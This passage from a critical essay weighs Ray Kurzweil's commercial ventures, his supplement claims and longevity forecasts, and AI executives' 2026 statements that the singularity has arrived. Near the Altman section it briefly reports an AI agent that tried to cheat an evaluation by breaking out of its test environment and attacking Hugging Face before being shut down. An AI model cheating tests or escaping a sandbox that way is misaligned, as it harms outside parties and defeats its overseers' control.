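| Beyond Imagination | 2018 | Co-founder | Humanoid robots |
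| Subsense | 2026 | Adviser | A link between brains and computers |

FatKat stands for "Financial Accelerating Transactions from Kurzweil Adaptive Technologies." Its software searches for patterns in financial markets, and its hedge fund began trading in 2006. Good audited returns over many years, which private hedge funds rarely publish, would be evidence of Kurzweil's skill at pattern recognition, but not of the law of accelerating returns.

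Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering. He had asked Google co-founder Larry Page to invest in a company based on the ideas in his new book, *How to Create a Mind*, and Page suggested he develop them at Google instead. His team later worked on Smart Reply, which suggests short replies to emails. Of all his commercial ties, this one is the hardest to explain as payment for his predictions, since Google had many engineers who could judge his technical work.

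Beyond Imagination, a humanoid robot company that Kurzweil founded with the scientist and filmmaker Harry Kloor, has much more to gain from Kurzweil's forecasts. In May 2025 the company said that the investment firm Gauntlet Ventures would back a $100 million funding round valuing the company at $500 million, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ray Kurzweil's humanoid robot startup in talks for $100 million investment* (2025). The company wants to use its robots in factories and drug plants. Reuters also noted that robotics had progressed slowly across the industry because the advances behind chatbots do not necessarily help a machine deal with the physical world.

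In an earlier press release about a manufacturing deal, Beyond Imagination quoted Kurzweil's prediction that "billions of humanoids" would come to market within twenty years. At the time, the company aimed to make 10,000 in five years. Even if a hundred firms each met that goal, the world would have a million humanoids after five years, and the number would then have to double every eighteen months to reach one billion on time. Consumer electronics can spread that fast; about a billion people had smartphones by 2012, five years after the first iPhone. But a humanoid robot is a large machine with many moving parts, more like a car, and the world took about a century to accumulate a billion cars and trucks.

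Kurzweil's newest venture is the closest to his idea of merging with machines. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, reports that he became an adviser to Subsense in September 2026. The company hopes people will inhale nanoparticles through the nose, which a cap with magnetic coils will then use to read or stimulate neurons. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Elon Musk's Neuralink has already put chips into the brains of roughly a dozen people, but its method requires drilling through the skull.

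Kurzweil also earns money from books and speeches. IEEE Spectrum called his speaking fees "very impressive" in 2010.

### Do the forecasts sell the products?

John Rennie, whose article in IEEE Spectrum criticized Kurzweil's scoring of his own predictions, wrote that Kurzweil's enterprises "ride on the credibility of Kurzweil's vision." This is true of Singularity University, whose name and advertising both come from his work. Rennie also suggested that the dates matter to customers, because a company that planned its products around self-driving cars or real-time speech translation arriving when Kurzweil expected them could have lost a great deal of money, even if both arrived eventually.

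The connection is less clear for the supplements. A marketing agency that redesigned the brand says in Digital Agency Network's *Massive Media Teams Up With Ray Kurzweil & Terry Grossman On TRANSCEND* that the founders' fame had grown since 2004 while their company was "failing to attract and retain new customers." The agency has an interest in making the old brand look bad, but the company probably would not have needed rescuing if Kurzweil's forecasts sold supplements easily.

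Kurzweil's best defense against the suspicion that he holds his views for profit is that he held them before the businesses existed. He made his first major forecasts in a book published in 1990, fourteen years before the supplement company and eighteen before the school. He was successful by then, having sold his reading machine company to Xerox in 1980. His interest in health also predates the supplement company. He learned in his thirties that he had diabetes, worked out his own diet, and published it in 1993 as *The 10% Solution for a Healthy Life*. He takes large numbers of supplements himself, which he would have no reason to do if he sold them only for profit.

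Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with Mitchell Kapor also shows that he is willing to be judged in public, but the sum is only slightly more than the price of one place on the executive program. If he loses, the damage to his reputation will matter more than the money.

The order of events rules out profit as the original reason for Kurzweil's beliefs, but profit could still have affected which ones he repeated, how confidently he stated them and how readily he gave them up. Commercial pressure could explain why he has never changed his 2045 date for the singularity, but so could stubbornness. He was just as sure of himself before he had courses to sell, so the record doesn't show which explanation is right.

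### "Exponential" as a management word

Singularity University uses "exponential" much more loosely than Kurzweil does in his charts. It promises an "exponential mindset" and offers experts in "exponential thinking." The latter term is useful when it means the habit of spotting exponential growth early. Managers who lack this habit can ignore a competitor for years because its sales are tiny, then find that it has overtaken them in three more doublings. Managers also need to ask when the growth will level off, but the word "exponential" doesn't suggest that it will.

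The word "exponential" lost more of its meaning in *Exponential Organizations* (2014), a business book by Salim Ismail, the school's first executive director, with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They define an exponential organization as one whose impact or output is at least ten times that of its peers because it uses new methods built on accelerating technologies. This definition compares organizations at one moment and doesn't measure their rate of growth. A company could meet it for twenty years without growing, while one that started small and doubled every year would not meet it at first.

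Nikola Danaylov, a blogger and podcaster who writes as Socrates and believes in the singularity, made one of the sharpest attacks on this language. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, he complains that Singularity University is not exponential by its own standards. He compares it with Wikipedia and Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, and thinks both educate far more people per dollar spent. In his view, Singularity University has mainly succeeded in charging more, hiring more and spreading its own legend.

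The comparison is fair on cost. Wikipedia can serve another million readers for very little, whereas a course with 120 seats needs another hotel and another week of speakers to serve another 120 people. The comparison is less fair as a judgment of value, because customers are also paying to meet one another, but this is still a familiar service business and grows as such businesses usually do.

The school's founders have also been more confident with paying customers than the evidence justified. The Daily Beast's *Singularity University the Harvard of Silicon Valley* describes a talk in which Diamandis told executives that self-driving cars would end all driving deaths within a decade, that AI would soon be better than the best doctors, and that excellent medical care would become essentially free. The forecast about doctors has been fairly accurate, since AI systems have beaten physicians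 at diagnosing difficult written cases. But about 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, more than in the year the school opened, and Americans spend more on health care every year. Both technologies improved a great deal, but the results he promised also depended on laws, insurance, old cars and the price of labor.

### Inevitability and public choice

Some critics worry more about the forecasts' effect on citizens than on customers. In a 2010 essay in *The New York Times*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier objected that technologists were creating a kind of religion in which people were supposed to wait politely for machines to make them obsolete. If a curve determines what will happen, voters seem to have little left to decide. The school's advertising has a similar effect, because it presents acceleration as a fact and sells leaders help in adapting to it. Toffler also believed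 in acceleration, but he proposed public bodies that could delay an invention.

Kurzweil does allow some choice about which technologies to develop. In *The Singularity Is Near* he supports giving up particular technologies that are too dangerous, a policy he calls "fine-grained relinquishment," and he favors strict rules for research on deadly viruses. He opposes giving up whole fields such as nanotechnology, because he thinks enforcing this would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground. The executive program also has a session on ethics and safety, and another in which participants weigh innovation against privacy.

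This answers the charge that he wants no limits at all, but his law still implies that no one can control the overall pace, which is doubtful. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023 although they still worked, and most countries forbid human cloning. Such decisions rarely stop a technology everywhere, and a rival country may gain from them. But they can change which technologies people live with for decades, which is a large part of what voters would want to influence. It is unknown whether Kurzweil's books discourage anyone from trying to influence technology. Readers who believe that superhuman AI is coming soon have been among those most eager to regulate it.

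### The evidence for the supplements

Kurzweil's financial interests are a reason to check his claims, and some need more checking than others. Many independent researchers have measured the falling price of computing, and he earns nothing directly when somebody believes it. The forecast of billions of robots has far less evidence behind it, and a company he co-founded benefits if people believe it. His financial interest is most direct in the supplements, where the evidence is weak and a reader who accepts the claim can order the product the same day.

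Kurzweil wrote two health books with Terry Grossman, a Colorado doctor: *Fantastic Voyage* (2004) and *Transcend* (2009). The two also started a supplement company, and Vitamin Retailer's directory entry, *Ray & Terry's Longevity Products, Inc*, lists Kurzweil as its chief executive. *Fantastic Voyage*, subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, ties the supplements to his forecasts by presenting today's diet, exercise and pills as a "bridge" to the biotechnology of the near future, which it predicts will keep people alive until nanotechnology can stop aging.

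The forecast makes a small benefit look enormous. Suppose a pill raises a person's chance of surviving the next twenty years by one in a thousand. The pill adds about a week to life expectancy if survivors can expect twenty more years, and a year if they can expect a thousand. Someone who believes the forecast may therefore feel justified in taking almost anything that might help. But by the same arithmetic, a pill that lowers the chance of survival by one in a thousand would take a year from a believer's life expectancy. The forecast magnifies both benefits and harms, so it is a reason to demand better evidence.

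Penguin Random House, the publisher of *Fantastic Voyage*, claimed that anyone who followed the book's program, including its "powerful anti-aging nutritional supplements," would be able to add years of healthy life. Some of the program is ordinary good advice, such as eating a balanced diet, but the supplements were products that the authors sold.

One of them is a multivitamin, reach.dog's *Total Care Daily Formula*, which an online shop sells for $49.05. The sales text quotes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* from June 2002 as saying that most people do not get an optimal amount of all vitamins from diet alone. The quotation is genuine, but it comes from a review by two doctors, not from the journal itself. In the next sentence, the doctors called it prudent for adults to take vitamins while strong evidence from randomized trials was still lacking.

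The most informative trial, the Physicians' Health Study II, reported its results ten years later. In it, 14,641 male American doctors aged fifty or over took either a common multivitamin or a placebo every day for about eleven years. The vitamins made no difference to heart attacks and strokes. Cancer was 8 percent less common among the men who took them, or about 13 fewer cases per thousand men over ten years, and this result was only just statistically significant. Their death rate was 6 percent lower, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

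Even if the lower death rate was real, it would add less than a year of life. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so a 6 percent lower risk is about that of someone eight months younger. A later trial, COSMOS, followed more than 21,000 older men and women for about three and a half years and found no clear effect on cancer, heart disease or deaths. Smaller studies within it found slightly better memory among people taking the vitamins.

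An ordinary multivitamin may therefore do a little good, and it seems to do little harm. The case for larger doses is weaker. The Total Care page says that many people need far more of some nutrients than the official recommendations, and it advertises "three powerful antioxidants." In SELECT, a trial of 35,533 men, those who took a high dose of vitamin E, an antioxidant, developed 17 percent more prostate cancer than those who took a placebo. None of these trials tested Kurzweil and Grossman's formula, so they do not show whether it helps or harms anyone. American law allows companies to sell supplements without first showing that they work.

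Kurzweil's company is a small part of a large industry whose sellers face the same temptation to overpromise. KFF Health News' *A Fountain of Youth Pill?* quotes a critic of other anti-aging products who sees a "financial incentive and inducement to overpromise before all the research is in." An MIT scientist co-founded Elysium, one of the companies it describes, which displays the names of Nobel laureates on its website. A distinguished reputation can persuade people to buy a pill, but Kurzweil earned his by building reading machines and making forecasts about computers, which doesn't show whether vitamins work.

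## The Singularity Is Nearer (2024) and the word's use by AI companies

Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book, in June 2024, about three years later than planned. By then ChatGPT had made human-level AI a common topic of conversation. He kept his main dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies announced that the singularity had already begun or was about to, almost two decades before Kurzweil's date, though most of them used the word differently than he did.

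### What changed from the 2005 book

In 2005 Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software for intelligence by scanning the brain. The sequel instead tells the history of neural networks, the method behind ChatGPT. A mostly favorable review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, summarizes this history. Kurzweil compares these networks with the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he describes as many copies of a module of about a hundred neurons. Each module learns a pattern, and higher modules combine the patterns below them into more abstract ideas. Researchers had tried the basic approach decades earlier, but they lacked the computing power and training examples to make it work well until the 2010s.

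Kurzweil admits that the resemblance to the brain is limited. He describes IBM's Watson, which beat two champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. One clue asked for an elected body with 736 members. Watson correctly answered the European Parliament, but its third choice was "universal suffrage." Kurzweil concludes that its thinking was "quite alien to our own."

Kurzweil wants to link the neocortex to computers in the cloud, which would act as extra layers of virtual neurons. In The American Scholar's *We Are the Borg*, the science writer Sam Kean asks how people could connect their brains to something so alien, and suspects that the result would be an incoherent jumble. This may be too pessimistic, since researchers have already trained neural networks to turn paralyzed people's brain signals into speech, and the networks don't have to work the way the patient's brain does. But turning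 intended words into sound is much easier than adding new thoughts, which nobody has shown to be possible.

The link also depends on nanobots, which Kurzweil once expected to start assisting the brain in the 2020s. He now predicts that "by the late 2030s" human thinking will be "largely nonbiological," which leaves little more than a decade to invent the nanobots, test them and persuade people to accept them.

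Kurzweil has also become less ambitious about 2045, though he hasn't changed the date. In 2005 he expected the artificial intelligence of 2045 to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. According to *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina* (Orf, 2026), a Croatian translation of an American magazine article, he now expects people to expand their intelligence a millionfold. A millionfold gain for everybody is a thousand times less than a billionfold one, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the 2005 figure counts all the computing power the world buys in a year.

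### Poverty, jobs and risk

Kurzweil gives much more space than before to evidence that life is improving. The share of people in extreme poverty fell by half between 1998 and 2018 (World Bank estimates put the fall at about two-thirds), and 87 percent of adults can read. Kean found this part stirring, and it is a useful corrective to the news. But these gains are weak evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Much of the fall in poverty happened in China and India, where farm workers moved into factories and services, and progress slowed after about 2015. Literacy can't rise above 100 percent, so it follows an S-curve and is already near the ceiling.

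Kurzweil cites a 2023 report by the consulting firm McKinsey, which found that existing technology could automate tasks that take up 63 percent of working time in rich countries. He thinks half of this automation, covering almost a third of working time, could happen by 2030 if companies adopt AI quickly, whereas McKinsey expected it to take until 2045. He expects new kinds of jobs to appear and a richer society to support people who can't retrain, but he concedes that an income does not replace the sense of purpose people get from work.

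The chapter on danger covers nuclear weapons, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. In 2005 a reviewer complained that Kurzweil had neglected the danger from AI, and he now distinguishes three ways it could cause harm. In misuse, the AI does what its operators want, which is to hurt someone. In outer misalignment, the operators mean well but specify the wrong goal. For example, a hospital might tell an AI to reduce deaths on its wards, and the AI might stop admitting the sickest patients. In inner misalignment, the goal is right, but the AI learns to pursue it in ways that produce bad behavior.

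Kurzweil's proposed remedies are less developed than his account of the dangers. He recommends a set of principles drafted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, and a pledge not to build weapons that choose their own targets. He notes that the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel have not taken the pledge. The Cato reviewer, who shares his dislike of heavy regulation, thought Kurzweil might be naive about governments, which could use AI to watch and censor their own citizens.

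Other reviewers split much as they had in 2005. Publishers Weekly called the book a "fanciful prognosis," and Becca Rothfeld of *The Washington Post* called it "a welter of free associations and shameless simplifications." Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review and, in a passage quoted by the publisher, Penguin Random House, warned readers not to underestimate Kurzweil's "capacity for predictive thinking." The publisher also prints an endorsement from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, though Suleyman disagrees with Kurzweil about AI consciousness. Kurzweil argues that if an AI declares itself conscious, people have no ethical basis for insisting that only biological beings can be conscious. Suleyman maintains that "AIs are not conscious" and that they must stay that way.

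### A year of life for every year lived

In the 2024 book, Kurzweil predicts that "the most diligent and informed people" will reach "longevity escape velocity" by around 2030 (quoted in Hopewell, 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'*). This is the point at which medicine adds at least a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. In a lecture at MIT in October 2025, and again in 2026, Kurzweil gave the date as 2032.

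| Year of the forecast | When medicine would add a year per year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | By 2011 | 10 |
| 2016 | 2029 | 13 |
| 2024 | About 2030, for the most diligent | 6 |
| 2026 | 2032 | 6 |

In twenty-five years the date has moved back by twenty-one.

The best data for testing the claim are life expectancies at older ages, since a fall in infant deaths raises life expectancy at birth without helping anyone who is already old. According to the US National Center for Health Statistics, an American aged 65 could expect to live about 17.6 more years in 2000, 19.1 in 2010 and 19.7 in 2024. Life expectancy at 65 therefore rose by nearly two months a year in the first decade and by about half a month a year after that. The slowdown began before the COVID-19 pandemic.

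The gap is slightly smaller than it looks, because a 65-year-old who survives to 66 has escaped that year's risk of dying and so loses only about nine months of remaining life expectancy, not twelve. Medicine has given back about one month a year since 2000, so progress would have to become eight or nine times as fast to offset the loss. Kurzweil could reply that this is only about three doublings. But the rate has been falling, and not only in the United States. In 2024 the gerontologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined ten populations, most of them among the world's longest-lived, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed since 1990.

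Kurzweil's case therefore depends on AI breaking the trend. He expects simulations of human biology to show whether a drug is safe and effective "in hours rather than the years that clinical trials typically require." AI can speed up the search for drugs. Gefen (2026), in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, describes attempts to rejuvenate damaged cells and slow the biological mechanisms of aging, but most are still in cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research. Researchers would also have to check the simulations against real patients before doctors could trust them, and it takes years to find out whether a treatment makes people live longer. Kean writes that there is "no Moore's Law for tomatoes," because plants need time to grow however fast computers become.

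Even optimists in the field are more cautious. Hopewell reports that Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research against aging, gives about even odds of reaching escape velocity by the mid-to-late 2030s, and that the geneticist George Church has suggested 2050. Kurzweil's 2030 prediction is hard to test because the "most diligent and informed" people already live longer than average. A fair test would be to choose a group in advance and see whether its members' risk of dying stops rising with age, as Kurzweil says it will.

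### Altman from 2025 to 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did more than anyone to bring the word "singularity" into corporate use. In his blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return. In theory, a traveler could cross the horizon of a very large black hole without noticing, which fits the essay's message that superintelligence is close but life feels much less strange than one might expect.

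Altman mostly uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change. He expects each wonder to become routine, and writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit." He also describes a weak form of Good's intelligence explosion, in which scientists use today's AI to build better AI. He borrows Vinge's term "event horizon" but rejects its main point, because he thinks he can see what lies beyond it. For example, he writes that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

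In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that people did those things in 1000 BCE too, so this amounts to predicting that people will still be alive. He takes the forecast of superintelligence seriously but objects to Altman's calm about it. Altman's plan is to make AI do what people really want over the long term, then make it cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz points out that Altman offers no method for the first step, on which everything else depends.

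In July 2026 Altman went further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The week before, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models had tried to cheat on an evaluation by breaking out of a test environment and attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, did not accept this as evidence of a singularity. The agent was still pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down.

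Then, on the a16z podcast of December 6, 2026, Altman said that people in San Francisco were right that "we are on the eve of the singularity." Taken literally, this put the singularity in the future, although his July statement had put it in the present. His first statement is consistent with the December one, since a traveler crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, but the July statement is consistent with neither. Altman seems to use the word for a general sense of how fast things are moving, without a threshold for deciding whether the singularity has happened.

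Altman's attitude to self-improving AI had changed more than his vocabulary. In 2025 he presented it as one of several helpful feedback loops. In December he said that his confidence in starting full recursive self-improvement without harm to people was "not super-high." He wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go, although he described himself as a natural accelerationist and said he regretted the conclusion. This is a concern about Good's intelligence explosion. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reports another reason he gave for limits, that people should still be able to "make good predictions about the future." Vinge had defined the singularity as the point where they no longer could, so Altman was now asking for a way to delay it.

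Accounts differ on who would set the limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*, reports that he wanted AI companies to agree on them, while according to Sanders, governments would impose them. The difference matters because companies can abandon a voluntary agreement when a rival gets ahead.

### Other company leaders

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects similar statements from other executives. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made one in the newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

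| Speaker | Date | Words | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceX | January 2026 | "we have entered the singularity" | Unclear, probably accelerating change |
| Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe | August 2026 | "the world had entered the singularity" | Accelerating change |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | October 2026 | "in the early stages of the singularity" | The event horizon, with the emphasis on speed |
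| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | By November 2026 | "in the foothills of the singularity" | Unclear |

The Collisons admitted that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked," but they gave a starting date of January 1. Stripe's new sign-ups rose by 50 percent in a year, the largest jump the company had seen, and the typical new business was earning 50 percent more than its predecessors had at the same stage. This is good evidence that AI helps people start businesses, but the figures cover only Stripe's customers, so they are weak evidence about the whole economy. Kahn also cites an analysis of census data in which the number of one-person firms rose by 20 percent while the creation of larger firms stayed roughly flat.

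Clark made the most detailed case, in a lecture to officials and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on October 17. Clark quoted Vinge and described a pace of scientific progress that people would struggle to follow. Clark also cited Anthropic's internal model, according to 财联社's *Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控* (2026), a Chinese news agency's report. In that model, AI could raise American output from a little over $30 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030 if the technology keeps advancing. The economy would have to grow by 9 or 10 percent a year, several times its usual rate. A strict follower of Vinge would not forecast output after the singularity, but this forecast can be checked in four years.

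Clark also asked for unusually strict international rules. Clark thought people still controlled AI but had only a few years left to build safeguards, and wrote in the newsletter of trying to be clear about "my own culpability."

### Kurzweil's singularity and theirs

Kurzweil works from trends that outsiders can measure, such as the price of computing, and he set his date of 2045 decades in advance. The company leaders describe products they are building, including models they have not released. They know things he could not have known in 2005, but nobody else can check their evidence, and they profit if investors believe them. Their statements don't confirm his forecast for 2045, because none of them claims that people have merged with machines, which is central to his singularity. They describe something closer to what he expected for around 2029.

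Kurzweil still expects humans to merge with AI. "We expand how we think. That's the definition of humans," he says in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026). In the same collection, the philosopher Susan Schneider warns that after enough changes the person who remains "may not even be you," so people who enhance themselves might unknowingly end their own lives.

Altman and Musk have both talked about merging too, partly as a way for people to keep control of machines smarter than they are. In December, Altman said that limits on AI need not last forever because "people will get smarter." Mowshowitz objects that in chess, a human and a computer playing together could beat a computer alone for some years, but computers improved until the human partner added nothing. If the same happens with thinking, a merged person's biological half would contribute nothing. That person might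 still enjoy understanding more, which matters to Kurzweil, but would not help control AI.

### Promotion or belief

Many commentators took Altman's statements as a sales pitch. Zeff (2025), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will have 'novel insights' next year*, calls the 2025 essay typical of Altman in "hyping up the promise of AGI" while playing down its arrival. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says many of his statements seem like "hustles" or "pitches," and that even the sincere ones read like a teenager's first science fiction novel.

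A rebuttal from the University of Sydney argues that AI models help to improve the systems around them but don't rewrite themselves, and that people start every round of improvement. This is a fair correction to claims that machines have already escaped control. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because Good's argument requires only that each machine can design a better successor, even if a person starts each round.

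Others think Altman meant what he wrote. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from Faster, Please!, describes him as "hardly a disinterested observer" but treats Altman's essay as a serious attempt to inform as well as persuade. *The Gentle Singularity; the Fast Takeoff* interprets his declaration that the takeoff had started as a report that AI had begun to help write the code for its successors. OpenAI had released Codex, an AI agent that writes software, less than four weeks before the declaration.

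Sam Altman's record counts against the charge of empty hype. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of new insights, and in October of that year OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model, which addressed more than 370 open problems. Like Kurzweil, he also held his beliefs before he had a related business. He was writing publicly about the dangers of superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI.

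The calls for limits are harder to interpret. A company that only wanted to sell its products would be unlikely to warn that the next step might go badly for people. But Clark spoke about a month before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and investors can also take a warning that people may soon be unable to control a product as a sign of how powerful it is. A shared limit would slow OpenAI's progress somewhat but protect it from being overtaken. A company that slowed down while its rivals did not would give much stronger evidence that it believed its own warnings.
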